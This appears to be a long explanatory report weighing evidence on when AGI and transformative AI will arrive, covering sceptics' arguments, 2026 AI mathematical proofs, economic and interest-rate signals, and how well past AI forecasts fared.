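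Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, which builds training tasks for AI, argues that human jobs draw on many abilities, that AI has acquired only some of them, and that each has taken years of work and a large increase in computing power. He therefore expects the remaining abilities to take a long time too. His argument doesn't depend on any single missing ingredient, but it is hard to test because there is no agreed list of abilities. It also assumes that abilities arrive more or less one at a time. Large language models learned to translate, summarise and write code from the same training, so several of the remaining abilities could also arrive together.

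### Their latest dates

The people who make these arguments don't all expect a long wait.

| Who | What is missing | Latest date found |
|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen | Algorithmic ideas | A 0.5% to 1% chance of AGI by 2030 (2025) |
| LeCun | World models and planning | Years, or even a decade, to get them working (October 2024) |
| Patel | Learning on the job | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 (November 2026) |
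| Erdil | Many separate abilities | A 50% chance of full automation by 2040 (November 2026) |

Only Erdil gives a median after 2035, and that median is for full automation, which is harder than AGI. According to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil also gives about a 20% chance that AI will improve itself past every human expert before 2029. In April 2025, Erdil was a guest on an episode of the same podcast titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*.

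LeCun's decade ends in 2034. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in an October 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AGI was also a decade away, which would put it right at the deadline. Benson-Tilsen gave no figure for 2035 in the debate, but his comments suggest he would consider even 20% too high.

Patel's forecast has changed the most. In his June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as people do. Earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November 2026, he expects superintelligence by 2030 and possibly in 2027.

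In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, published eleven days later, Patel still argues that the learning gap makes models less productive in ordinary jobs. But he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers first, and automated research to bring the rest soon afterwards. A missing ability delays AGI only until it is found, and AI may do much of the research needed to find it.

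### The debate between Benson-Tilsen and Demski

Demski made a similar argument in 2025, when he put the chance of superintelligence by about 2030 at 50% to 60%. Benson-Tilsen asked what could justify such a high number. He suspected that people with short timelines were reasoning that because AI keeps succeeding at more tasks, it will soon succeed at truly novel ones. He agreed that AI was succeeding at more tasks but asked why anyone should expect this trend to extend to truly novel ones.

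Demski first argued that GPT-2 wrote roughly like a middle-school pupil, GPT-4 like an undergraduate and Claude 3 Opus like a graduate student, and that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped just at human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that it would be no coincidence, because the models had learned from human writing and might be unable to go beyond it. Demski conceded that this defeated his argument as he had stated it.

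Demski then argued that companies were removing the limit. A model that only imitates text can at best do what people can write down. When people rate its answers, the limit rises to what people can recognise as good. When a computer checks its answers, human ability no longer sets the limit. Companies had introduced both newer methods within two years, with ChatGPT in November 2022 and the first reasoning models in September 2024, and he expected them to find more.

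Benson-Tilsen thought this was still extrapolation from a graph. He compared it to seeing carriages go from one horse to two, four and eight, and concluding that horses would soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become powerful enough to move enormous loads, but only because people invented engines. Similarly, AI could keep improving for decades while needing a new idea at each stage.

They also disagreed about data efficiency. Demski had once thought that language models were inherently inefficient at learning from data. He changed his mind because of the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on about as much language as a child encounters. With some design changes and repeated passes through the data, those models reached roughly the level of GPT-2. Benson-Tilsen objected that GPT-2 was far behind the models of 2025. Demski replied that the BabyLM teams had tiny budgets and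 that a large company might do much better. The result shows that data efficiency can improve a good deal without abandoning current methods, but not that it can reach human level.

An audience member at an earlier live discussion had objected more generally that Demski could suggest a fix for each weakness Benson-Tilsen named, but there would always be another that nobody had thought of. On this view, someone who expects AGI soon needs a theory of intelligence that covers all the gaps in advance.

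Demski replied that the comparison works for AI safety, where a single missed problem with a superintelligent system could be fatal, but not for building more capable AI, where researchers can try another training method whenever one fails. He also argued that people don't have to close every gap themselves, because AI only has to become good enough at AI research to take over the search.

The reply about retries is a good answer to the demand for a complete theory, because researchers rarely had one before they built something that worked. But it doesn't address how many attempts they will need, which determines the arrival date.

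Benson-Tilsen answered the other reply by arguing that automation would probably not speed up the relevant research by much more than a factor of two. He thought the ideas that matter come from long struggle, so most researchers never have one, and ten times as much free time would not produce ten times as many. He also doubted that AI companies were looking for such ideas. Demski thought the bottleneck in AI was putting ideas into practice. A professor's idea for a new kind of AI might take several generations of graduate students 30 years to build. If AI could program it in weeks, researchers could try the many ideas that nobody has had time to test.

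By the end, Demski had lowered his estimate to about 30% by 2030. He had concluded that a date that early required either that one or two more big changes in training would be enough, or that scaling alone would work before the money ran short around 2028. Benson-Tilsen did not change his view and still wanted evidence that the models were even slightly creative.

METR's assessment of Anthropic supports Demski on one point. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says that AI labour has already sped up research without being held back by a shortage of chips, which rules out the strongest claims that such a shortage would hold it back. This doesn't settle the debate, because Benson-Tilsen had said in advance that he wasn't talking about how fast companies could do what they were already doing.

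One commenter thought models were weakest at pursuing goals over time, since they couldn't run a simulated vending machine sensibly. The commenter offered a clearer test, promising to reconsider if time horizons on realistic software tasks passed 8 to 16 hours. Horizons on METR's tasks have since passed 16 hours, though success rates on real work at OpenAI imply a much shorter horizon. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, another sceptical post from 2025, now includes the note "It looks like I was wrong!"

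### What the mathematical proofs of 2026 show

Language models no longer do badly on novel problems, at least in mathematics. In 2025 Demski and Benson-Tilsen agreed that models did badly on such problems. Demski found that they could explain category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, like a good textbook, but made basic mistakes when he asked them to apply it in an unfamiliar way.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, the first somewhat famous problem that a language model had resolved, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. In August an unreleased version of Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns where a certain function equals zero and has consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. But Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*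 (2026) reports that it improved a long-standing result, raising the proven minimum share of those zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids, in September, and released 706 significant results at once in October.

On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it to 76,000 lines, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*.

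Experts had expected to wait much longer. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters had given only a 10% chance that by the end of the year anyone would solve another of the Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis.

These results refute the claim that language models can only repeat what people have already worked out, and the claim that learning from human writing must limit AI to human level, at least where a computer can check the answers. LeCun's argument about accumulating errors also fails here, because when Lean rejects a step, the model can try another. If each of the proof's 17 million lines had carried even a one-in-a-million chance of an irrecoverable mistake, the proof would have had about a 1 in 24 million chance of being right.

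Even if the models only combine known ideas, as a sceptic could still say, that is now a much weaker reason to expect a long wait. If combining known ideas is enough to settle problems that defeated mathematicians for generations, it may also be enough for a good deal of AI research. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, found some support for the sceptic's view in an earlier OpenAI proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* quotes him as saying that the earlier proof uses many things "that people had toyed with" but had never managed to put together. At first glance, he thought the proof of the full hypothesis was completely different.

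Benson-Tilsen's own claim was narrower. He named three things that language models probably wouldn't do in the next few years: independently invent many mathematical concepts as interesting as those people invent, do insightful science on their own, or match the models of the time using 300 times less training data. He later thought the last figure should have been 1,000 or 3,000.

The Riemann proof comes closest to the prediction about concepts. Tao said in March that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or an unexpected connection between two areas, so this one may well contain concepts that mathematicians will find interesting. Mathematicians haven't yet had time to find out. Claude also didn't work alone. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* reports that Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude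 towards a simpler version of the problem, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps that he does not yet fully understand.

The proofs don't show whether models learn efficiently from data, since a model can prove a great theorem after reading more than a person could in thousands of lifetimes. Data efficiency still matters for jobs with little data to learn from, such as running a particular company.

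These mathematical results are also weak evidence about work that can't be checked, because no other field has a checker as strict as Lean. Understanding AI suggests that AI might be able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics but still struggle to plan a wedding. A wedding planner can't test many seating plans on the same guests and keep the best one.

The proofs also don't show whether AI can choose which problems to work on. People posed all the famous problems that AI solved in 2026, some more than a century earlier. An opinion article, Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*, argues that AI could produce hundreds of thousands of variations on a theorem, nearly all of them dead ends, and that telling which ones matter will become the scarce skill. That skill is close to research taste, and METR's results on designing tests suggest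 that models are still weak at it.

These remaining gaps are a better reason to doubt that AI will do nearly all jobs soon than to doubt that it will automate AI research. Progress in AI research is harder to check than a mathematical proof but easier to check than a wedding plan. Developers can measure whether a new training method produces a better model, although each test takes time and chips, and the results on a small model may not hold for a large one. The gaps will delay AGI past 2035 only if automated researchers can't close them in time.

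### What the AAAI survey implies about dates

Many AI researchers have doubted that existing methods are enough. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of the respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

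The survey question wasn't about when AGI would arrive, though people sometimes cite the answers as evidence that it is far away. LeCun agrees with the majority, yet thought the new methods he favours might take no more than a decade. AI companies also develop new methods while scaling up the ones they have. Training models to reason was a new method in 2024, and someone who had said in 2022 that scaling wouldn't be enough could count it as the kind of idea they thought was missing. The survey came out more than a year before the results in mathematics, which may have changed some respondents' minds.

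To estimate when transformative AI will arrive if something is missing, we need to know how many ideas are missing and how quickly researchers find them. Demski counted one major change in training about every two years. Benson-Tilsen thinks the ideas that matter are much rarer. In the table below, we assume that researchers find ideas at random times but a steady average rate. Over the nine years to the end of 2035, they would find 4.5 on average at Demski's rate, or 0.9 at a rate of one per decade.

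| Ideas still missing | Chance of finding them all by the end of 2035, at one every two years | At one every ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 59% |
| 2 | 94% | 23% |
| 3 | 83% | 6% |
| 5 | 47% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 9% | Almost none |

At the faster rate, someone would have to think at least eight ideas are missing to be 90% confident that AGI won't arrive by 2035. At the slower rate, three would be enough. These figures could be too high, because developers need time to turn an idea into a working system, or too low, because AI may help find the ideas.

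## Evidence from the economy

Economic data bear more directly on transformative AI than on AGI. If a company built an AI that matched people at all desk work, the next month's output and employment figures would look much the same. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, so it also requires firms to buy the AI, trust it and change how they work. Ordinary economic statistics are therefore strong evidence that a transformation hasn't begun, but weak evidence about how soon AGI will arrive.

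### Growth, jobs and use

So far, AI has affected GDP largely through construction. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported chips. GDP rises by $4 billion that year even if nobody ever uses the chips. If the company spends the same amount the next year, construction adds nothing to growth that year. Lasting growth has to come from people using AI to produce more with the same effort.

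Morningstar's *What's Actually Driving Bond Yields Higher* (2026) forecast in October that the US economy would grow 2.3% in 2026 and 2.1% in 2027. It attributes much of the economy's strength to spending on AI, which is adding demand when the economy is already near full capacity. It argues that companies will eventually have to either cut jobs to earn a return on that spending or cut the spending, and that the job cuts haven't happened yet. The consensus forecast for 2028 is 2.1% growth and 4.2% unemployment, so most economists don't expect a transformation by then.

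GDP also leaves out much of what people gain from cheap or free services. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a mid-2026 survey of the expert panel. The median expert estimated that the average American chatbot user would want about $450 to give up AI for a month, or roughly $5,400 a year. In 2019 experiments, people valued search engines at more than three times as much, yet search engines didn't transform economic growth, so people can value a technology highly even if it isn't transformative.

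Studies of AI's effect on employment have reached different results. In August 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in 11 Danish occupations. The Danish study covers an earlier period and workers of all ages, so both findings could be right. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom reduced recruitment in fields such as software, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of AI on young Americans.

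The Danish workers said chatbots saved them about 3% of their time. If half of all workers saved that much and used the time productively, output per hour would rise by about 1.5%. Spread over three years, that is half a percentage point a year, which ordinary fluctuations in productivity could easily hide.

The invented example below is a test of whether such figures could reveal a transformation two years away. AI use adds the same amount to economic growth this year in a fast world and a slow one. Its contribution then triples every year in the fast world and grows by a fifth a year in the slow one.

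| Year | Added to growth in the fast world | Added to growth in the slow world |
|---|---|---|
| This year | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| Next year | 0.9 points | 0.4 points |
| In two years | 2.7 points | 0.4 points |
| In three years | 8.1 points | 0.5 points |

We could not tell from this year's growth which of these worlds we are in. Next year's gap of half a percentage point could be noise, and even the gap two years from now might at first look like an ordinary boom, since US growth reached about 4% in the late 1990s. GDP data would probably confirm such a transformation only once it was under way.

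Other measures might give earlier warning. In the fast world, the share of working hours in which people use AI should be rising steeply, and employers should be cutting experienced staff as well as hiring fewer beginners. The share of firms that use AI is less informative, because a firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that uses AI to do all its accounting. AI companies' revenue is growing quickly, which fits the fast world better, but it is still only about 0.1% of world output.

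### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for a slow transformation in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They separate three processes that move at different speeds: inventing new AI methods, developing useful applications, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but developers then need to make products reliable enough for a hospital or bank, which in turn needs to change its procedures, staffing and rules. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades.

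Their main example is electrification. Power stations opened in the early 1880s, but many factory owners replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, which required new buildings, new training and new ways of managing. The process took about 40 years, and better generators alone could not have brought about these changes.

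Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people try AI quickly, but they distinguish trying it from depending on it. They cite an August 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are too old to describe use today, but they show why user numbers can make adoption look nearly complete when most work hasn't changed.

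On this view, someone could accept every trend in AI capability and still doubt that transformative AI will arrive by 2035. The argument gives much less reason to doubt that AGI will arrive by then, because the slowest steps come after AGI is invented.

### AI that can deploy itself

A sufficiently capable AI might be able to redesign an office, which electric motors couldn't do for a factory. In Astral Codex Ten's post on AI timelines, Scott Alexander notes that a company adopting computers had to find IT staff, security experts and specialist software. AGI could do that work itself. It could start connecting itself to a company's systems the day after the company signed a contract, and it could also train the staff.

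An AI that can do a whole remote job also requires less reorganisation than one that can do only parts of it. A manager could give it an email account and assign it work as if it were a new contractor. Even if established firms refused to adopt it, new firms could use it from the start and take their customers.

Alexander still expects adoption to take time. Personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. AI has so far spread faster by nearly every measure, so his median estimate of the gap between ability and use is ten years. He considers regulation the strongest reason to expect a longer gap, though he estimates it has delayed Waymo's driverless cars by only about five years.

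He also gives a 50% chance that AI will surpass the top human geniuses in most fields within four years after AGI arrives. In most of his scenarios, AI therefore becomes superhuman before the economy has fully adopted human-level AI. Yet in his most likely scenario, GDP takes off only after 2035, in the late 2030s and early 2040s.

The two sides disagree partly because they have different kinds of AI in mind. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument fits AI that needs people to check its work and do what it can't, which is how most organisations have used AI so far. The argument applies much less well to AI that can run a firm. Even that AI would need someone to give it access to confidential records and accept legal responsibility for its mistakes. Those decisions could take years in medicine or government but an afternoon in a small software company, so the first effects would probably be concentrated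 in a few industries.

AI research should be one of the fastest industries to adopt AI, because AI companies can use their own models without first persuading a cautious customer. If automated researchers doubled the world's rate of technological progress, AI could become transformative while most businesses were still deciding whether to buy it, and adoption surveys would give little warning.

### Physical work

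Robots would spread more slowly than better software, which could reach every office in a day, because each robot has to be built. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, most of them arms fixed in place. The table shows how many robots the world would add between 2027 and 2035 if production started from that level in 2026.

| Yearly growth in production | Robots built in 2035 | Total built, 2027–2035 |
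|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million | 8 million |
| 40% | 11 million | 37 million |
| 100% | 280 million | 550 million |

If robot production grew 40% a year, there would be only about one new robot for every 95 of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers, although a robot can work longer hours than a person. If production doubled every year, robots would make a large difference by 2035, but more than half of them would arrive in the final year. Robot makers would by then be producing about three times as many machines as the car industry makes cars.

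Robots also need to be good enough. Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, reported in November 2025 that its machines had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts over 11 months at a BMW factory. The work was useful, but it was one repeated task in a place designed for machines, so it is weak evidence about whether a robot could repair the plumbing in an unfamiliar house. Robot software is also improving quickly, so a result from 2025 is a poor guide to what robots can do now.

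A shortage of robots would delay HLMI and full automation of labour, but not AI that matches top experts at desk work. It would not rule out transformative AI either, since people could carry out experiments and build factories under AI direction. But relying on people for this work would limit how fast the economy could grow until there were enough robots to help them.

### The interest-rate argument

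Long-term interest rates may contain a forecast of the economy, because people who lend money for 30 years have a reason to care what it will be like over that time. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that people who expect to be far richer later have less reason to save now. If many people think this way, borrowers must offer higher interest to attract savings. Interest rates also rise if many people expect AI to kill everyone, because they would never get to spend their savings.

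The simplest version of the argument is a formula called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + θ × g

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), ρ measures impatience and includes the risk of death, g is the expected growth of consumption, and θ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to having little now and a lot later. With the common assumptions that ρ is 1% and θ is 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and expected growth of 10% gives 11%. If θ were 2, those rates would be 5% and 21%.

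Actual rates are far lower. On 23 November 2026, inflation-protected US government bonds paid real rates of 2.58% over five years, 2.78% over ten and 3.19% over thirty, according to the German market report *US-Anleihen* (2026).

This comparison is too simple because it assumes that 10% growth is certain and starts immediately, which nobody expects. In the next table, growth stays at 2% until the end of 2035 and may then jump to 10%, with ρ still at 1% and θ at 1.

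| Chance that growth jumps to 10% in 2036 | 10-year real rate | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| 90% | 3.7% | 7.4% |
| 100% | 3.8% | 8.6% |

Ten-year rates barely move, because nine of the ten years come before the boom. Thirty-year rates also rise less than one might expect when the probability of a boom is moderate. A bond's fixed payment is worth most to lenders if they turn out relatively poor, so they give extra weight to the possibility that the boom never comes.

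If bond investors were 90% confident of such a jump, 30-year rates should be several percentage points higher than they are. A 10% or 20% chance would add only 0.3 to 0.6 points, too little to distinguish from other influences on rates. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin similarly says that expected growth of 10% or more would clearly raise rates, but that the effect of 5% growth would be hard to detect.

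The median member of the expert panel expects advanced economies to be growing by 5% a year in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and gives only a one-in-ten chance that growth will be 10% or more. If the panel is right, AI could be extremely capable without raising growth enough to show up in bond prices.

### Why rates have risen

In an earlier post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used a fuller model in which AI either raises growth to 30% a year or, with a 15% chance, causes human extinction. In this model, a 20% chance of such AI by 2043 raised the 30-year rate by 1.1 percentage points, and a 45% chance raised it by about three. A 50% chance by 2032 raised it by 6.5 points. The actual rate was 1.6% at the time, and they concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" transformative AI within ten years.

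The rate has since doubled. If AI had caused the whole 1.6-point increase, their model would imply a 20% to 45% chance by 2043. But there are other explanations. Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) attributes the rise in 2026 mostly to an inflation shock. Morningstar emphasises the strength of the economy, including the demand created by AI investment. Companies that borrow to build data centres push up rates even if the data centres turn out to be a mistake.

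A Reuters columnist suggests that long-term bond markets may at last be adjusting to AI. In *What's not to like about rising bond yields?*, Kirchner thinks investors may be pricing bonds between scenarios because they are reasonably unsure how fast AI will spread. The increase in yields fits neither idea well. According to Morningstar, two-year yields rose 1.17 percentage points in 2026 and 30-year yields only 0.49. An expected boom in the 2030s should have raised the 30-year yield more.

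Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied how bond yields moved around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus users moved their AGI forecasts earlier.

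This is the opposite of what the simple argument predicts. In a standard model, it implies that the average release lowered investors' expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered their estimate of the annual chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss explanations in which investors expect more growth. If the gains go mainly to rich people who save most of their income, demand for safe assets will rise, which lowers rates. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also question whether falling yields mean that investors have become more pessimistic about growth. Faster growth would improve the government's finances, which could make its bonds safer and more attractive.

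The kind of release may also matter. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields rose around releases of models whose weights anyone can download and fell around releases of models that companies keep to themselves. This would make sense if investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely.

The natural rate, the real short-term interest rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed, has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) added up its changes in the three days around each piece of AI news and found a total fall of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government borrowing explained about a fifth of the rise, and news from the central bank explained none of it. Their method would miss beliefs that change gradually between releases, but their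 results don't support the idea that AI news has driven rates up.

### How much weight the forecast deserves

The interest-rate argument works only if people who expect transformative AI can move bond prices. Few bond traders seem to think about AI in these terms, and many don't look more than a year or two ahead, since a war or a pandemic could ruin even a well-reasoned longer bet. Those who do expect a transformation have limited money. Chow and colleagues estimated that investors could make $1 trillion if rates were three percentage points too low, but someone with $10 million can't correct a $17 trillion market, and could run out of cash before being proved right. The bet would also never pay off if AI killed everyone overnight.

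Chow and colleagues reply that someone will usually trade when large profits are available. They cite the economist Armen Alchian, who inferred that the hydrogen bomb used lithium from the jump in lithium producers' shares after the 1954 tests. That example shows how well markets can uncover a fact that some people already know, whereas nobody yet knows when transformative AI will arrive.

Faster growth also doesn't have to raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". People may save more to afford new goods that AI creates and they badly want, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life. Expectations about inequality could push rates either way. Rich people's savings could lower rates, but *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025)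 models households that compete for wealth because it will determine their share of AI labour. In that model, one-year rates rise to 10–16% before the AI arrives.

Current interest rates are still reasonable evidence that investors as a group don't expect explosive growth by the mid-2030s. They are much weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, because AI could match top experts in 2032 and growth could stay at 4% or 5% for years while firms adapted and factories built robots.

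## How past AI forecasts turned out

A confident forecast about 2035 deserves more trust if earlier AI forecasts were accurate. People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and every predicted date that has passed was too early. Forecasts of narrower achievements, such as scores on a mathematics test, have recently been too late more often than too early.

The early misses are weaker evidence against AGI forecasts than they seem, because until AGI arrives, we can identify only the predictions that were too early. A prediction of AGI by 1985 failed in 1985, but nobody can yet show that a prediction of 2100 is too late. Narrower milestones allow a fairer test because AI has already reached many of them, so we can see errors in both directions.

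### The first predictions

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. Simon also wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Critics usually quote this from a 1965 book, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced early forecasts to their sources for Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960 and finds the surrounding passage more careful. Simon was predicting what machines could do, and he expected people to keep many jobs that involve rough physical surroundings or face-to-face service, where machines would have the smallest advantage. Even so, no machine could do all human work by 1980 or 1985.

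The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that a machine that could set off explosive scientific progress would exist by 1978. In 1970 he guessed 1994, give or take ten years, so his expected wait had grown from 16 years to 24. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. *Life* magazine later quoted him as saying human-level AI would arrive in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it, and the article contained many errors.

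Other researchers were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected AI at adult human level within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. The 50 years ended in 2022, so about six in ten respondents predicted human-level AI too early. Muehlhauser also found that after about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about programs for narrow commercial tasks. It is therefore an exaggeration to say that experts have been promising AGI continuously for 70 years.

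### Always 20 years away

According to an old joke, human-level AI is always 20 years away. Armstrong and Sotala tested this in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), using a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. In 34 of them, that year was 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The pattern looked similar for experts, non-experts and the 15 predictions that had already failed, so Armstrong and Sotala saw no sign that expertise helped.

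The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the public spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column about whether a prediction relied on expert authority, which put Ray Kurzweil and several others in both groups. They accept the error. Armstrong then compared the predictions by profession. The predictions do cluster 10 to 25 years ahead, but much more strongly among people working on AGI, with 54% of their predictions in that range, compared with 27% for other AI researchers.

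Published predictions are also a skewed sample. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) guesses that the median predicted date in some groups is about two decades too early because optimists are more likely to join them. It also guesses that predictions volunteered in public give dates up to a decade earlier than survey answers do.

The clustering doesn't prove that the predictions were wrong. By Muehlhauser's count, about 70% of the forecasts in one such collection came from the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s, and people one writer interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Anyone who said in those interviews that AI was 16 to 25 years away was predicting a date between 2027 and 2037, a range that includes many current forecasts.

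### The 2022 tournament

In a 2016 survey, AI researchers predicted fairly well when AI would reach 32 milestones. About seven years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed their predictions and judged them "just right" overall. AI's language skills had improved faster than the researchers expected, and it could already write school essays. Its game-playing and robotics had improved more slowly than they expected, and it still couldn't fold laundry.

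Later forecasters did worse. In 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which teams debated the questions and wrote down their reasons. They made their last changes on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out. One question asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. According to Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, these were the median probabilities:

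| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 75% |
| AI experts (only five people) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

The tournament also asked when an easier milestone would be reached, a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test, answer expert questions, solve programming problems and learn a difficult Atari game. The superforecasters' median date was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120, so they gave even this milestone about a 5% chance of arriving before 2035.

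The superforecasters' answers were not very consistent, so their probabilities are best read as rough impressions. In a survey just after the tournament, their median estimate of the chance of AGI by 2070 was 13%, under a definition based on AI replacing human labour. About 26% of them gave it at least even odds by 2070, but 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years.

We now know the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on four AI questions.

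| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

All four happened, which suggests poor calibration. But they all happened because language models improved much faster than the forecasters expected, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

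Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as nuclear weapons and renewable energy, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in either group did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue.

### Forecasts of the past two years

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel also seems to have underestimated AI progress. In a survey in April and May 2026, panelists forecast what METR's longest 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

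Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December would mean a doubling about every seven months, so the panelists' forecasts fit METR's long-run average. At the more recent rate of one doubling every four months, the horizon would reach about 6.4 hours.

Benjamin Todd, who is also on the panel, had predicted six hours. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most. AI researchers did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, as the progress they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18. For example, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Eighteen months later, in September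 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions, though that is only one company.

Almost everyone underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. Claude and a mathematician solved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

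Todd blames two mistakes. He often forecast progress halfway between the old trend and the faster one since 2024, because he didn't know whether the faster one would last. He also treated each percentage point on a test as equally hard to gain. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. Someone who expects two more points every six months would predict 10% two years after the 2% score, but if the score keeps doubling, it will reach 32%.

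Todd's ranking of the groups is weaker evidence than the individual misses, because all the forecasts cover the same short period, in which progress sped up. People who always expect fast progress would look best in such a period even if they had no forecasting skill.

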